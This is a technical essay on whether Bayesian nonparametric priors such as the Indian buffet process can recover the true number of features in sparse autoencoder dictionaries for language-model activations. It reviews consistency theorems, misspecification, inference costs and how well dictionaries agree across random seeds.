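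Miller and Harrison (2013) extend the failure to a wide class of models in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor Process Mixtures for the Number of Components*. For data from any finite mixture of multivariate Gaussians, among other families, the posterior probability of the true number does not approach 1 as the amount of data grows. They attribute this mainly to the prior strongly favouring, for a given number of clusters, partitions in which some clusters are tiny. The growth of the prior's expected number of clusters matters less. Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022) support this explanation in *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* by proving the same inconsistency for several models that cap the number of components, whenever the true number is below the cap.

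Overestimating the number of components can matter little in practice, because the surplus clusters hold few points. In simulations, Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022) found that Dirichlet process mixtures overestimate the number only to a limited degree in ordinary-sized samples (*Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*).

These theorems do not cover the IBP, but it has the same weakness. Under the ordinary IBP, the expected number of latents that fire on exactly m tokens is α/m, regardless of corpus length. With α = 50, the prior expects 50 latents that fire once and 25 that fire twice. If the true features already explain the data, adding a latent that fires on one token will again change the likelihood by a factor that averages 1, so the likelihood does not in general favor removing these latents.

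In high dimensions, however, the average is misleading. Suppose d = 512 and each coordinate of the new direction has a prior variance equal to the noise variance. The extra latent then multiplies the likelihood of a typical token by about e⁻⁴⁹. This factor still averages 1, but only because of tokens so rare that one would need around 10³⁴ tokens to see them, so the spurious latents would be absent on any real corpus. They return if the prior favours much shorter directions. With a prior standard deviation a third of the noise's, the factor for a typical token is about a quarter, and a corpus of ordinary length would contain enough favourable tokens for spurious latents to appear.

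### Four factors

Ohn tested the IBP directly against his convergent version, whose expected number of features levels off. He used a sparse factor model, in which each data point is a vector of p observed variables:

Y = B z + noise

The matrix B has a row for each variable and a column for each factor, and z contains the data point's scores on the factors. Here the IBP is a prior over which variables depend on which factors, so its rows are observed variables rather than data points. For a neural network, the rows would be the coordinates of the activation, and a longer corpus would not add more rows.

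The artificial data had four factors, and only ten of the variables depended on them. Each data set had 50 data points and between 50 and 300 variables, and Ohn repeated each setting 100 times. As the number of variables grew, the IBP increasingly overestimated the number of factors, while the convergent version stayed close to four.

The settings gave the convergent prior an advantage, though. Its prior mean was about one factor at every size, while the IBP's, by the formulas in the paper, was about 18 for 50 variables and 34 for 300. The experiment shows that a prior with a high mean can inflate the estimate when there are only 50 data points. A comparison with equal prior means would be needed to show how much of the difference comes from the growth law.

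### What the positive results require

Some priors do recover the number of factors. Ohn, Lin and Kim (2023), in *A Bayesian sparse factor model with adaptive posterior concentration*, use a prior that penalises the product of two numbers: the number of factors, and the number of variables that depend on any factor. Write r for the true number of factors, s for the true number of variables involved, n for the number of data points and λ for a bound on the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. Their theorem requires that

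- r is at most p/2, and λ is at most of order s
- the quantity λ√(s r ln(max(p, n))/n) goes to zero
- the weakest factor adds more variance than a constant multiple of that quantity.

The posterior then concentrates on values from r to slightly above r. It concentrates on r exactly if r is also at most of order ln(max(p, n))/ln n.

Other methods also need a requirement like this one on the weakest factor. Ohn and colleagues prove that if factors may be weaker than a similar threshold, every method has some case in which it gets the count wrong at least a quarter of the time. A method can therefore reliably count only factors that are strong enough to detect with the data available.

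Simulations by Ohn and colleagues also show that the IBP's estimate of the number of factors is very sensitive to α. They used 100 data points, 1,000 variables and one, three or five factors. An earlier theorem had shown that a two-parameter IBP is consistent if α shrinks as a power of p that depends on the true s, so they tried α = 10⁻⁶⁰, 10⁻⁷⁵ and 10⁻⁹⁰. The two larger values overestimated the number of factors, while the smallest was right in some cases and far too low in others. With their own prior, the posterior concentrated on the true number in all nine combinations of r and s, using a single setting.

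The theorem does not guarantee recovery for sparse autoencoders. A dictionary for activations in superposition has more directions than dimensions, but the theorem allows at most half as many directions as dimensions. The condition for exact recovery is also severe for a large corpus, because once n exceeds p, the ratio of logarithms is 1 and the number of factors must stay below some constant. And because the factor scores are Gaussian, the model uses only the covariance matrix of the data, which has d rows and cannot identify more than d factors.

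In *Posterior Contraction Rate of Sparse Latent Feature Models with Application to Proteomics*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2019) study a model closer to the one that Griffiths and Ghahramani combined with the IBP. They prove that under an IBP prior the posterior can converge to the true similarity matrix, ZZᵀ, whose entries count the features that each pair of objects shares. If each feature belongs to few objects, the theorem requires the number of observations to grow faster than p(ln p)², where p is again the number of rows. For a dictionary with tokens as rows, the observations are the coordinates of the activation. There are then 8 billion rows and only 512 observations, far fewer than the theorem requires.

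Even knowing ZZᵀ exactly would not determine the number of features. Suppose one feature belongs to tokens 1 and 2, another to tokens 1 and 3, and a third to tokens 2 and 3. Each token has two features, and each pair of tokens shares one. Now suppose instead that all three tokens share one feature and each also has one of its own. Each token still has two features and each pair still shares one, so ZZᵀ is the same, but there are now four features instead of three. After averaging over Gaussian directions, the likelihood depends on Z only through ZZᵀ, so no measurement of these activations can distinguish the two descriptions, and only the prior on Z can make one more probable than the other. The same holds if we replace each token with a large group of tokens.

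### When the components have slightly the wrong shape

When the data come from the kind of model being fitted, as they have so far, putting a prior directly on the number of components is a simple fix for the Dirichlet process's inconsistency in ordinary mixtures. Agostino Nobile proved in 1994 that this recovers the true number under mild conditions. Miller and Harrison recommend it but warn that a misspecified model would probably affect such estimates severely.

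Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) prove a formal version of this warning in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*. Suppose no finite mixture of the model's components matches the data distribution exactly, but larger and larger mixtures can approximate it as closely as we like. Then, under some regularity conditions, which Gaussians with unknown means and covariances satisfy, the posterior probability of any given finite number of components goes to 0 as the dataset grows, however small the misfit is.

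The proof starts from the fact that, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on mixtures whose overall distribution is close to the true one. Mixtures with at most k components cannot get arbitrarily close, because a sequence of them that converged to the true distribution would have a limit with at most k components, and no such mixture matches the true distribution. Some neighborhood of the true distribution therefore contains no mixture with k or fewer components, and the posterior eventually puts nearly all its probability in that neighborhood. This holds for every k, so the posterior probability of any fixed number of components goes to zero. If the prior caps the number of components, the posterior typically concentrates at the cap.

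Cai and colleagues illustrate this by fitting Gaussian mixtures to samples of 50 to 10,000 points. When the data came from one or two Gaussians, the posterior concentrated on the right number of components. When the data came from one or two Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, the inferred number kept rising as the sample grew. It also rose when 99 percent of the data came from two Gaussians and 1 percent from a Laplace distribution.

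The same pattern appeared in gene expression data. One data set had measurements of 558 genes in 3,008 cells from the mouse brain. With 100 cells, the posterior agreed with the accepted number of cell types, but with more cells it moved to larger and larger numbers. It looked concentrated at each sample size, so a researcher with only one sample would have had no warning. In a second data set, of 203 samples of human lung tissue, the count was also about right for the smallest subsets and grew with larger ones.

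The model in the gene expression example makes the crude assumption that genes are independent within each cell type, so the example does not show the effect of a slight misfit. Cai and colleagues present it as an illustration, not a careful analysis of the cells. They also note that a count from a finite sample may still be useful if one accounts for its dependence on sample size. Similarly, Chaumeny and colleagues found in simulations that misspecification led to considerable overestimates of the number of clusters, but the results were often still interpretable.

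### What carries over to dictionaries

The theorem is about mixtures, so it does not prove that the posterior over dictionary sizes diverges. But the second step of its argument applies to dictionaries with little change. If K is fixed and the lengths of the directions, the firing rates and the other parameters stay within fixed bounds, the distributions that a dictionary can produce form a closed set. If the true distribution is outside that set, it is a positive distance away, and a larger dictionary that gets closer will have a higher posterior probability given enough data.

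Larger dictionaries may not always get closer to the true distribution. Mixtures of Gaussians can approximate almost any distribution, but dictionaries whose latents fire independently are more limited. For example, suppose every token has exactly one of three equally common colours. Independent on-off latents will sometimes produce no colour or two colours at once, and if the noise level is known, adding latents cannot remove this discrepancy. The posterior would then approach the best available approximation. The inferred number of latents diverges if each added latent slightly improves the approximation, but it can settle if some finite dictionary is already as good as any larger one.

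We don't know which of these is true of a language model's activations. Reconstruction error falls steadily as the dictionary gets wider, which suggests continued improvement, but reconstruction error is not the same as fit under a probability model.

### A test case for splitting

We can work out whether the posterior favors splitting a parent latent into two children, which is the case that matters most here. Suppose the parent fires on m tokens, and each token actually contains exactly one of two features, with each feature present on half of the tokens. Both features have strength 1, and their directions lie at a distance δ on either side of the parent's. The noise has standard deviation σ in every dimension, and it is always clear that one of the two features is present.

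Suppose first that the model assigns each token to one child, as a sparse autoencoder does, and assigns it correctly. This reduces the average squared error by δ², which raises the log likelihood by δ²/2σ² per occurrence. The code, however, now has to specify which child fired. Under the IBP, replacing a rare latent that fires m times with two that fire m/2 times each lowers the log prior by about m ln 2, or one bit per occurrence. For 80,000 occurrences in 8 billion tokens, the exact formula gives 0.693 nats per occurrence, which is ln 2 to three decimal places. So an even split pays if

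δ²/2σ² > ln 2, or δ > 1.18σ

In a layer of 512 dimensions, the penalty for the second direction raises this threshold to about 1.20σ. But a fit that also estimates the assignments will sometimes fit the noise, which makes the split look better than it is. If each token goes to the nearer child and each child moves to the average of its tokens, the threshold before adding the direction penalty falls to about 1.02σ.

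Now suppose that the model averages over the two assignments, as a marginal likelihood should. Let y be the token's position along the line between the children, measured from the parent. The average gain in log likelihood per occurrence is

E[ln cosh(δy/σ²)] − δ²/2σ²

For small u, ln cosh u is about u²/2 − u⁴/12. The average of y² is σ² + δ², and the average of y⁴ is about 3σ⁴. Substituting these, the terms in δ² cancel and leave

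δ⁴/2σ⁴ − δ⁴/4σ⁴ = δ⁴/4σ⁴

The gain is positive for every δ above zero and exactly equals δ²/2σ² minus the information that the activation carries about which child fired. Averaging therefore replaces the fixed penalty of one bit with a smaller one, which goes to zero as the children become impossible to tell apart.

The table compares the approximation with numerical integration. The last column gives the number of occurrences at which the averaged gain exceeds a BIC penalty of (512/2) ln m for the second direction.

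| δ/σ | Net gain with correct hard assignments (nats) | δ⁴/4σ⁴ | Exact gain with averaging (nats) | Occurrences needed with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.66 | 0.00098 | 0.00094 | 4.2 million |
| 0.5 | −0.57 | 0.0156 | 0.0136 | 230,000 |
| 1 | −0.19 | 0.25 | 0.163 | 15,000 |
| 1.18 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.280 | 8,200 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 4.00 | 1.37 | 1,350 |

The approximation is good up to about half of σ and much too high beyond that. The conclusion does not depend on the approximation, because the exact gain is also positive.

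The two treatments fail in opposite ways. Hard assignments never justify an even split between two real features 0.5σ from the parent, however long the corpus, whereas averaging justifies a split for any real difference once there is enough text. With averaging, a latent with 80,000 occurrences would split if δ were above about 0.65σ, and ten times as much text would lower that threshold to about 0.37σ.

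Consistency requires this when the two features are real. But averaging also favors a split when there is only one feature and the noise differs slightly from what the model assumes. Suppose the noise variance along one direction is 1 percent larger than assumed. Two false children with δ = 0.1σ reproduce the extra spread and gain about 0.01²/4, or 0.000025 nats per occurrence. After about 200 million occurrences, the total gain is large enough to favor the split. If the variance is 10 percent too large, this takes between one and two million. An autoencoder's residual is unlikely to have the same variance in every direction to within 1 percent, so common latents could split for this reason alone. Hard assignments are safer here because splitting pure noise in half gains only 0.32 nats per occurrence and loses 0.69.

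For continuous features, averaging gives the count described earlier, which is stable but depends on the noise. Suppose activations are spread evenly along a line and the latents sit at regular intervals. At a spacing of 2σ, the fit is within 0.00005 nats per occurrence of a perfect fit, and at a spacing of σ the shortfall is below 10⁻¹⁷ nats, so more data would hardly ever justify a closer spacing.

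### Remedies that need a tolerance

Statisticians have proposed several ways to get a reliable count from such models. One is to learn α from the data instead of fixing it. Alamichel and colleagues report that Filippo Ascolani and colleagues proved in 2022 that a prior on α can make Dirichlet process mixtures consistent. When the data have few clusters, the estimate of α is small, which makes spurious clusters rarer. But the improvement is slow. In the single-Gaussian example, with an exponential prior of mean 1, α is still about 0.09 after 10,000 points and 0.04 after 8 billion. Chaumeny and colleagues say it is also unclear whether the result holds for multivariate Gaussians with unknown covariance, the usual choice for clustering.

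Learning α does not help much against misfit. If an extra component improves the fit by a fixed amount per token, its total advantage grows in proportion to the number of tokens, N, while the effect of an ordinary prior on α grows far more slowly. To cancel that advantage, α would have to shrink exponentially with N, like exp(−cN). The constant c would be the smallest improvement per token that justifies another component, and someone would have to choose it.

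A second remedy is to clean up the surplus components after fitting. The merge-truncate-merge algorithm, introduced by Aritra Guha and colleagues, merges components that are close together and removes those with little weight. Alamichel and colleagues prove that the resulting count is consistent for several kinds of mixture, provided that the fitted components and weights converge to the true ones at a known rate. This rate determines how close components must be to merge, and it differs between models. For one-dimensional Gaussian components of known width under a Pitman–Yor prior, Alamichel and colleagues give a rate of 1/√(ln n), where n is the number of data points. This falls only from 0.33 to 0.21 between 10,000 and 8 billion points. The rate must also be multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify, so in practice the user picks the merging distance.

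For a dictionary, that choice means deciding how similar two latents for "the" must be to count as one. If the directions come from a continuous feature, the number of features changes with the merging distance, so there is no true number to find.

Merging can also happen within the prior. Judith Rousseau and Kerrie Mengersen showed in 2011 that a mixture with too many components can empty the surplus ones if the prior on the weights favours small values strongly enough. If it favours them less strongly, the surplus components duplicate real ones. The emptied components' weights approach zero without reaching it, so counting the rest again requires a cut-off. Reporting one representative clustering, as many researchers do, involves a similar decision. Chaumeny and colleagues note that a common method has separate penalties for wrongly joining and wrongly separating two points, and that the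 ratio of these penalties can significantly affect the number of clusters.

The third remedy deals with misspecification directly. Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson proposed coarsened posteriors in 2019. An ordinary posterior assumes that the model produced exactly the observed data. A coarsened posterior assumes only that it produced data with a similar distribution. In a convenient approximation, one raises the likelihood to the power

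N₀/(N₀ + N)

where N₀ is a number that the user sets. With few data the power is close to 1, and the result is nearly the ordinary posterior. With many, the total evidence stops growing and is worth about N₀ tokens. Alamichel and colleagues cite the method's use in counting components when the data come from skewed versions of the model's Gaussians.

Limiting the evidence for each latent would stop the count from rising with the corpus. In the split test, a limit of 230,000 occurrences means that two children closer than 0.5σ to their parent never separate. The limit on evidence therefore also determines how small a difference can count as two features, and the table converts one into the other. Miller and Dunson's approach usefully makes this tolerance explicit, as a distance between distributions.

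However, a single tolerance for the whole corpus treats rare and common features differently. Suppose N₀ is 10 million tokens. A latent that fires on one token in ten keeps a million occurrences' worth of evidence and can still split finely, while one that fires on one token in 100,000 keeps only 100. In 512 dimensions, the penalty for the rare latent's direction is about 12 nats per occurrence, so it must reduce the squared error by 24σ² each time it fires to be included. An N₀ low enough to stop common latents from splitting can therefore remove real but rare features.

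## Fitting such priors to billions of activations

Coarsening changes which posterior we want, but we still have to compute it. With the 8 billion activations of Bricken and colleagues and a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the code matrix has about 10¹⁵ on-off entries, so there are roughly 2 to the power 10¹⁵ possible matrices. Every practical method approximates the posterior over these matrices, and the approximation can change the inferred number of features.

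### Gibbs sampling

A Gibbs sampler starts from an arbitrary code matrix and dictionary, then redraws one unknown at a time from its distribution given all the others. Doshi-Velez (2009), in *The Indian Buffet Process*, explains how this works for the linear-Gaussian model. The order of the tokens doesn't matter under the IBP, so the sampler can treat whichever token it is updating as the last customer. One sweep goes as follows:

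1. For token i and latent k, count the m other tokens on which the latent fires. Switch the latent on with odds of m/(N − m) × exp((‖r‖² − ‖r − dₖ‖²)/2σ²), where r is what the token's other active latents leave unexplained. If m is zero, the latent disappears.
2. Draw a number of new latents for this token from Poisson(α/N), and draw their directions from the prior. Accept them with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old one, or 1 if the ratio is larger.
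3. After the last token, redraw the dictionary given the codes.

After enough sweeps, the values of K+ from successive sweeps approximate its posterior distribution.

Step 2 is a bottleneck on a large corpus. The sampler proposes an average of α/N new latents per token, or α per sweep. With α = 50, that is about 50 new latents in a sweep through all 8 billion tokens. The sampler draws their directions from the prior, and in 512 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with any given feature. Even if the sampler accepted and kept every proposal, it would need over 2,000 sweeps to build a dictionary of 100,000 latents.

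A collapsed sampler averages over all possible dictionaries instead of guessing feature directions. This makes every activation depend on every other, so the time per sweep grows with the cube of the number of activations. *Accelerated Sampling for the Indian Buffet Process* (Doshi-Velez and Ghahramani, 2009) reduces this to linear growth. Its sampler stores the posterior over the dictionary, removes one activation's contribution, updates that activation's codes, and adds the contribution back. This is mathematically equivalent to collapsed sampling. On 4,400 recordings of brain activity, a collapsed sweep took 31 hours and an accelerated sweep took 22 seconds.

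The largest data set in that comparison had 10,000 segments of a piano recording, each described by 161 numbers. The number of features ranged from 15 to 80 on a set of 2,600 photographs of faces. Doshi-Velez reports that further methods, including a parallel sampler, extend inference to 100,000 observations.

Even on small data, the samples may not describe the uncertainty about K+. On artificial data with at most 500 observations, the sampler took about 50 sweeps to produce the equivalent of one independent sample. Doshi-Velez also found that replacing random draws with greedy improvement gave solutions of almost the same quality. She attributes this to the posterior being so sharply peaked on large data sets that the sampler never leaves the first peak it reaches. A narrow spread of K+ in one run may therefore describe only one peak of the posterior.

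*Sparse Infinite Random Feature Latent Variable Modeling* (Zhang, 2022) uses a slice sampler, which draws a random threshold below the frequency of the rarest active latent and ignores latents with frequencies below that threshold for the round. Each round therefore considers a finite number of latents, but that number isn't fixed in advance. The paper also learns α from the data. Given the codes, the posterior mean of α is close to K+/H(N), which depends on the number of latents used but not on how many fire on each token. If the codes used 131,072 latents over 8 billion tokens, the learned α would be about 5,600, even with 50 latents active per token. Learning α would therefore not correct the ordinary IBP's mismatch between L0 and dictionary size.

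### Truncated variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. *Variational Inference for the Indian Buffet Process* (Doshi-Velez, Miller and colleagues, 2009) approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution that has a separate probability for each entry of the code matrix, and adjusts those probabilities to maximise a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. The approximation includes at most K latents, where K is called the truncation level.

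They also bound the error that truncation causes when the data come from the prior. With W for the distance between the truncated and full distributions of the data (a quarter of the integrated absolute difference), the bound is

W ≤ 1 − exp(−Nα (α/(1 + α))ᴷ)

The truncation bound limits the probability that any of the N tokens uses a latent beyond the first K. For 8 billion tokens and α = 50, keeping about 1,580 latents lowers the bound to 1 percent. But the bound holds only for data that follow the prior, and the expected number of latents under the prior is about 1,169. If the activations support 100,000 latents, a truncation at 1,580 satisfies the bound but still discards most of them.

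Their experiments show the truncation level acting as a dictionary size. On 721 face photographs, they report these results for the version based on the infinite IBP:

| Truncation level | Running time | Log likelihood of held-out data (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 minutes | −1.051 |
| 10 | 11 minutes | −0.914 |
| 25 | 5.3 hours | −0.750 |

The fit was still improving at the largest level tested, so the experiment does not establish an upper limit on the number of features. The result was clearer on a simpler data set of 245 samples from ten microphones that recorded five speakers. A Gibbs sampler with a fixed limit on the number of features improved its fit from −0.744 to −0.422 as the limit rose from two to five, but only to −0.421 at nine. The variational method was slower and less accurate than Gibbs sampling on these data, but much better on the faces, where the sampler got stuck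 at a poor solution.

### Encoders and streams

Storing a separate probability for each token and latent would require 10¹⁵ numbers for the Bricken corpus. A variational autoencoder avoids this by training an encoder to compute the probabilities from each input. *Structured Variational Autoencoders for the Beta-Bernoulli Process* (Singh, Ling and Doshi-Velez) combines such an encoder with an IBP prior truncated at 100 features. It replaces on-off variables with smooth approximations during training so that gradients can pass through them.

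Singh and colleagues set α = 10 on images of handwritten digits, but the average image used about 18 features, even though they multiplied one of the penalties for departing from the prior by 10,000. They conclude that the prior did not regularise the model enough, because using more features improved the reconstruction. This is unsurprising, since the prior has a small effect next to a likelihood summed over many pixels, but it means that α did not control L0 in practice.

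Schaeffer, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Streaming Inference for Infinite Feature Models*, process observations one at a time and can add features as they go. They rewrite the two-parameter IBP as a running sum. The prior probability that latent k fires on token n is

(sum of its probabilities on earlier tokens)/(β + n − 1) + (probability that token n is the first to use it)

With α = 2 and β = 1, the first latent fires on the first token with probability 0.865. For the second token, the formula gives half of this plus 0.086, or 0.518. During fitting, the running sum holds probabilities that already reflect the earlier data, so the method doesn't need to revisit old tokens. Its average running time grows only slightly faster than the number of observations.

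This is the IBP method closest to how researchers train sparse autoencoders. Schaeffer and colleagues report that it matched or beat many slower methods on tables of gene expression and patient data, and they also applied it to handwritten digits. They show that it approximately minimises the squared error plus a fixed penalty γ² for each feature used. A latent that reduces the squared error by 0.05 each time it fires is then worth keeping after 20γ² firings. The number of latents therefore depends on γ and can still grow with the corpus.

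In *Spectral Methods for Nonparametric Models*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2017) estimate the dictionary from averages of products of the data's coordinates, which avoids both sampling and iterative code updates. They estimate the number of features from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix after subtracting the noise. The method is fast, but like the Gaussian factor models described earlier, it cannot count more than d features.

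### Dictionaries for image patches

The closest working precedent for an overcomplete dictionary comes from image processing. In 2009, Mingyuan Zhou and colleagues placed a beta process prior on a dictionary for small image patches. The beta process is the distribution over frequencies that underlies the IBP. They modeled each patch as a sum of dictionary entries, each with an on-off variable and a Gaussian strength. A Gibbs sampler estimates the dictionary, the codes and the noise variance together. They set a generous upper limit on the number of entries, and the sampler infers how many the patches use.

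The Bayesian method removed noise from photographs roughly as well as K-SVD, a standard dictionary-learning algorithm, when K-SVD was given the correct noise variance. K-SVD did worse when given the wrong variance, whereas the Bayesian method learned the variance from the image. This is an advantage over the autoencoder's loss, which cannot separate noise from sparsity.

But good denoising does not show that the inferred dictionary size is correct, because a photograph has no known number of dictionary entries to compare with, and dictionaries of different sizes can remove noise about equally well. Denoising an image is also a much smaller problem. A 512 × 512 image has 255,025 overlapping patches of 8 × 8 pixels, about 31,000 times fewer than the 8 billion activations of Bricken and colleagues.

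### The cost at the scale of a language model

An accelerated Gibbs sweep takes on the order of N(K² + Kd) operations. Training a sparse autoencoder for one pass over the data takes roughly 6NKd multiplications, counting the encoder, the decoder and their gradients. For 131,072 latents in 512 dimensions, one sweep therefore takes about as much computation as 43 training runs. Doshi-Velez ran up to 500 sweeps on real data, which at this size would equal more than 20,000 training runs.

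Memory is a further obstacle. The accelerated sampler stores a K × K matrix of posterior covariances. At four bytes per number, that is 69 gigabytes for 131,072 latents and 1.1 petabytes for the 16 million latents of Gao and colleagues. Unlike an autoencoder, which recomputes the codes when needed, a sampler also has to store every token's active latents between sweeps. For 50 latents on each of 8 billion tokens, this takes about 850 gigabytes.

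Stochastic variational methods with encoders need little enough compute to handle billions of activations, so they are the more realistic option. But they use a fixed truncation level, a factorised posterior and a one-pass encoder, each of which can affect the feature count.

### A truncation level is a width

If a truncated model uses all K of its available latents, we learn only that the limit was too low for this model, as with the face photographs. If it uses fewer, the unused latents may be unneeded, or they may be badly trained, like many dead latents.

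Raising the truncation level and refitting can help distinguish the two. If the count stayed at 40,000 with truncation levels of 65,536, 131,072 and 262,144, that would be good evidence that the truncation level was not determining it. If the count instead grew like the square root of the truncation level, as in the image-generator dictionaries of Skierś and colleagues, the truncation level would be just another arbitrary choice of width.

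### Factorised posteriors and duplicate latents

A factorised posterior treats a token's latents as independent, so it cannot represent that exactly one of two latents is on. For example, if two identical latents each have squared length 25σ² and a token needs one of them, the exact posterior gives each a probability of one half and never has both on. A factorised posterior with the same probabilities has both on a quarter of the time and neither on another quarter, which adds 6.2 nats to the expected reconstruction penalty and saves only 1.4 nats elsewhere in the objective.

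The best factorised posterior therefore picks one latent with near certainty, and its bound on the evidence is about ln 2 (0.69 nats) too low on each occurrence. Hard assignments had the same penalty in the earlier test of splitting, so for strong latents a factorised posterior can keep two real features merged where exact averaging would separate them.

In practice, the estimated number of features can also be too high. On an artificial data set with five true features, Singh and colleagues found that the factorised model learned duplicated features and negated copies of others. Unneeded features also shrank towards zero without disappearing, so the count depended on a cut-off.

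Duplicates survive because inference changes one entry at a time. Suppose two identical latents of squared length 100σ² each fire on 40,000 of 8 billion tokens. To merge them, a Gibbs sampler must move tokens from one to the other, and for each token it has to switch the first latent off before switching the second on. In between, neither latent explains the token, which lowers the log likelihood by 50 nats and raises the log prior by only about 12. The chance of this step is about 1 in 10¹⁶, so the duplicates would persist for any feasible number of sweeps.

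A sampler can instead propose to merge or split whole latents at once. Doshi-Velez found that simple proposals of this kind rarely succeed as the number of dimensions grows. This seriously limits their use for counting latents, because the count depends on whether the sampler merges or splits them.

### What a one-pass encoder misses

When two latents have overlapping directions, evidence for one is partly evidence for the other. Exact inference handles this by explaining away, which means that once one latent accounts for the shared part of the activation, the other becomes less probable. Most one-pass encoders cannot do this exactly, by the theorem of Vafaii and colleagues described earlier.

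A prior such as ARD may remove a latent if the encoder misses some of its firings, because the latent then appears less useful than it is. If the encoder fires a latent wrongly, those false firings keep it in use.

BeFOND, a method by Vafaii and colleagues, replaces the encoder with repeated updates. Each latent has an on-off variable and a learned prior probability of firing, and overlapping latents suppress one another until the code settles. On artificial data, removing these interactions worsened recovery of the true directions, and the effect grew as the directions overlapped more.

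Better codes alone may not be enough. Vafaii and colleagues cite experiments in which replacing an autoencoder's encoder with iterative inference failed to close the gap in feature recovery, because the dictionary was poor. They attribute part of the problem to rare features. In ordinary gradient descent, the updates to a latent that fires with probability p are scaled by p, so rare latents learn slowly. If frequencies follow Zipf's law across 131,072 latents, the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least 131,072 times as long to learn as the fastest. Even with Adam, a common optimiser that rescales updates, their bound on this ratio in a simplified case is the square root of 131,072, about 360. A count taken when training stops could therefore miss features that the data support but that have barely begun to be learned.

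BeFOND corrects for frequency in its dictionary updates. Vafaii and colleagues tested it on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 50 million tokens and between 16,384 and 524,288 latents. One test measured whether changing latents could alter one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without disturbing others. At the largest width, BeFOND scored 0.827, compared with 0.748 for a TopK-style autoencoder trained on the same number of tokens and about 0.756 for Gemma Scope, which was trained on 8 billion. An iterative method with a similar factorised posterior but an ordinary optimiser scored 0.685, so iterative inference alone does not explain the improvement.

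BeFOND applies a sparse Bayesian model directly to language-model activations, but the researchers set each dictionary size by hand rather than inferring it. Its scores kept improving up to the largest size, while the other autoencoders trained on 50 million tokens mostly levelled off. We might have concluded from that plateau alone that the dictionary was large enough, even though better inference and learning could still use more latents.

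### An autoencoder that trims itself

Some autoencoders do adjust their own width. *SOSAE* (Modi, Lim and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the L1 penalty on unit k by (1 + α)ᵏ, where α > 0 is a setting unrelated to the IBP's α. The penalty grows exponentially with k, so activity concentrates in the early units and the rest can be removed.

| Images | Starting width | Final width | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
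| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 400 | 94 | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 800 | 208 | 26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 800 | 256 | 32% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1,024 | 239 | 23.3% |

A simple classifier was about as accurate with the trimmed codes as with the best untrimmed alternative. But these results don't show that the method finds a width set by the data. Each collection had only one starting width, and the method kept a similar share of the units every time. How fast the penalty grows also affects the point at which it outweighs the benefit of using another unit. These autoencoders are also narrower than their inputs, so they don't test the method on the overcomplete dictionaries needed for superposition.

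### An experiment with a known count

Vafaii and colleagues' artificial data could be used to test an inferred width directly. It has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with correlations between them and a wide range of frequencies. In their largest test, the dictionary also had 16,384 latents, so the right width was set in advance. An experimenter could instead set the truncation level to 8,192, 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 in turn, add an IBP or ARD prior, and compare the inferred counts.

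With 100 million tokens, ten rounds of inference at the largest width would take on the order of 10¹⁷ multiplications, which is feasible on a single modern accelerator. The comparison should use the number of features that occur often enough to detect, since K* may include some that rarely appear. It should also match latents to the true directions one to one. Otherwise, 1,000 missing features and 1,000 duplicate latents would cancel out and give a correct total.

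Each fit should be repeated from several starting dictionaries: random directions, the true dictionary, the true dictionary with some features duplicated, and the true dictionary with some pairs of features merged. If a run that starts from the true dictionary moves to a different number of features and improves its objective, the objective scores a wrong dictionary above the true one. If that run stays at the true dictionary while runs from random directions end with worse objective values, the optimiser is failing to find the better solution.

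A smaller version could isolate the effect of the factorised posterior. Twenty on-off features in ten dimensions give 2²⁰, or about a million, possible codes per token, few enough to sum over exactly. The experimenter could fit the same prior using exact sums, a factorised posterior and a one-pass encoder, then compare the three feature counts.

If the count is right on these data, the next step is to change the data so that they slightly violate the model's assumptions. One could add noise that is 1 percent stronger in some directions than in others, or replace some single-direction features with circles. Before using circles, the experimenter would have to decide whether each one should count as one feature, two dimensions, or as many latents as the noise allows.

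## Is there a true number of features?

An experimenter who builds artificial data can decide whether a circle counts as one feature or two. Nobody made that decision for a trained language model, so there may be no true number to find. One argument that there isn't runs as follows:

1. A true number requires a privileged set of features, one that is correct however anyone looks for it.
2. If such a set exists, dictionaries with different widths, random seeds and training methods should all find it.
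3. They do not.
4. So there is no true number.

### A number without a unique set

The first premise is too strong. A plane has exactly two dimensions, although no pair of axes in it is the right one. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 feature directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. TopK autoencoders with different random seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but latents for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane's number of dimensions is definite, but it differs from the number of features used to generate the data there.

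A count can also survive when directions are not unique. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, discuss a child feature that never occurs without its parent. Write a for their directions and z for their strengths. For any λ ≥ 0,

z_parent a_parent + z_child a_child = (z_parent + λ z_child) a_parent + z_child (a_child − λ a_parent)

Both sides describe the same activation with two features that fire on the same tokens as before, but the child's direction differs. Two runs could therefore learn different directions for the child and still both find two features.

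### How far runs with different seeds agree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents each on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The autoencoders saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then paired the latents one to one to maximize the similarity of the paired directions, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They call a latent shared if it has the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

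Only 42 percent of latents were shared between seeds. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was 30 percent. The share of latents found in only one dictionary fell slowly as more dictionaries were trained, and with nine seeds it was still about 35 percent. Many of these latents had explanations that predicted well when they would fire, so they were not simply noise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features a model uses.

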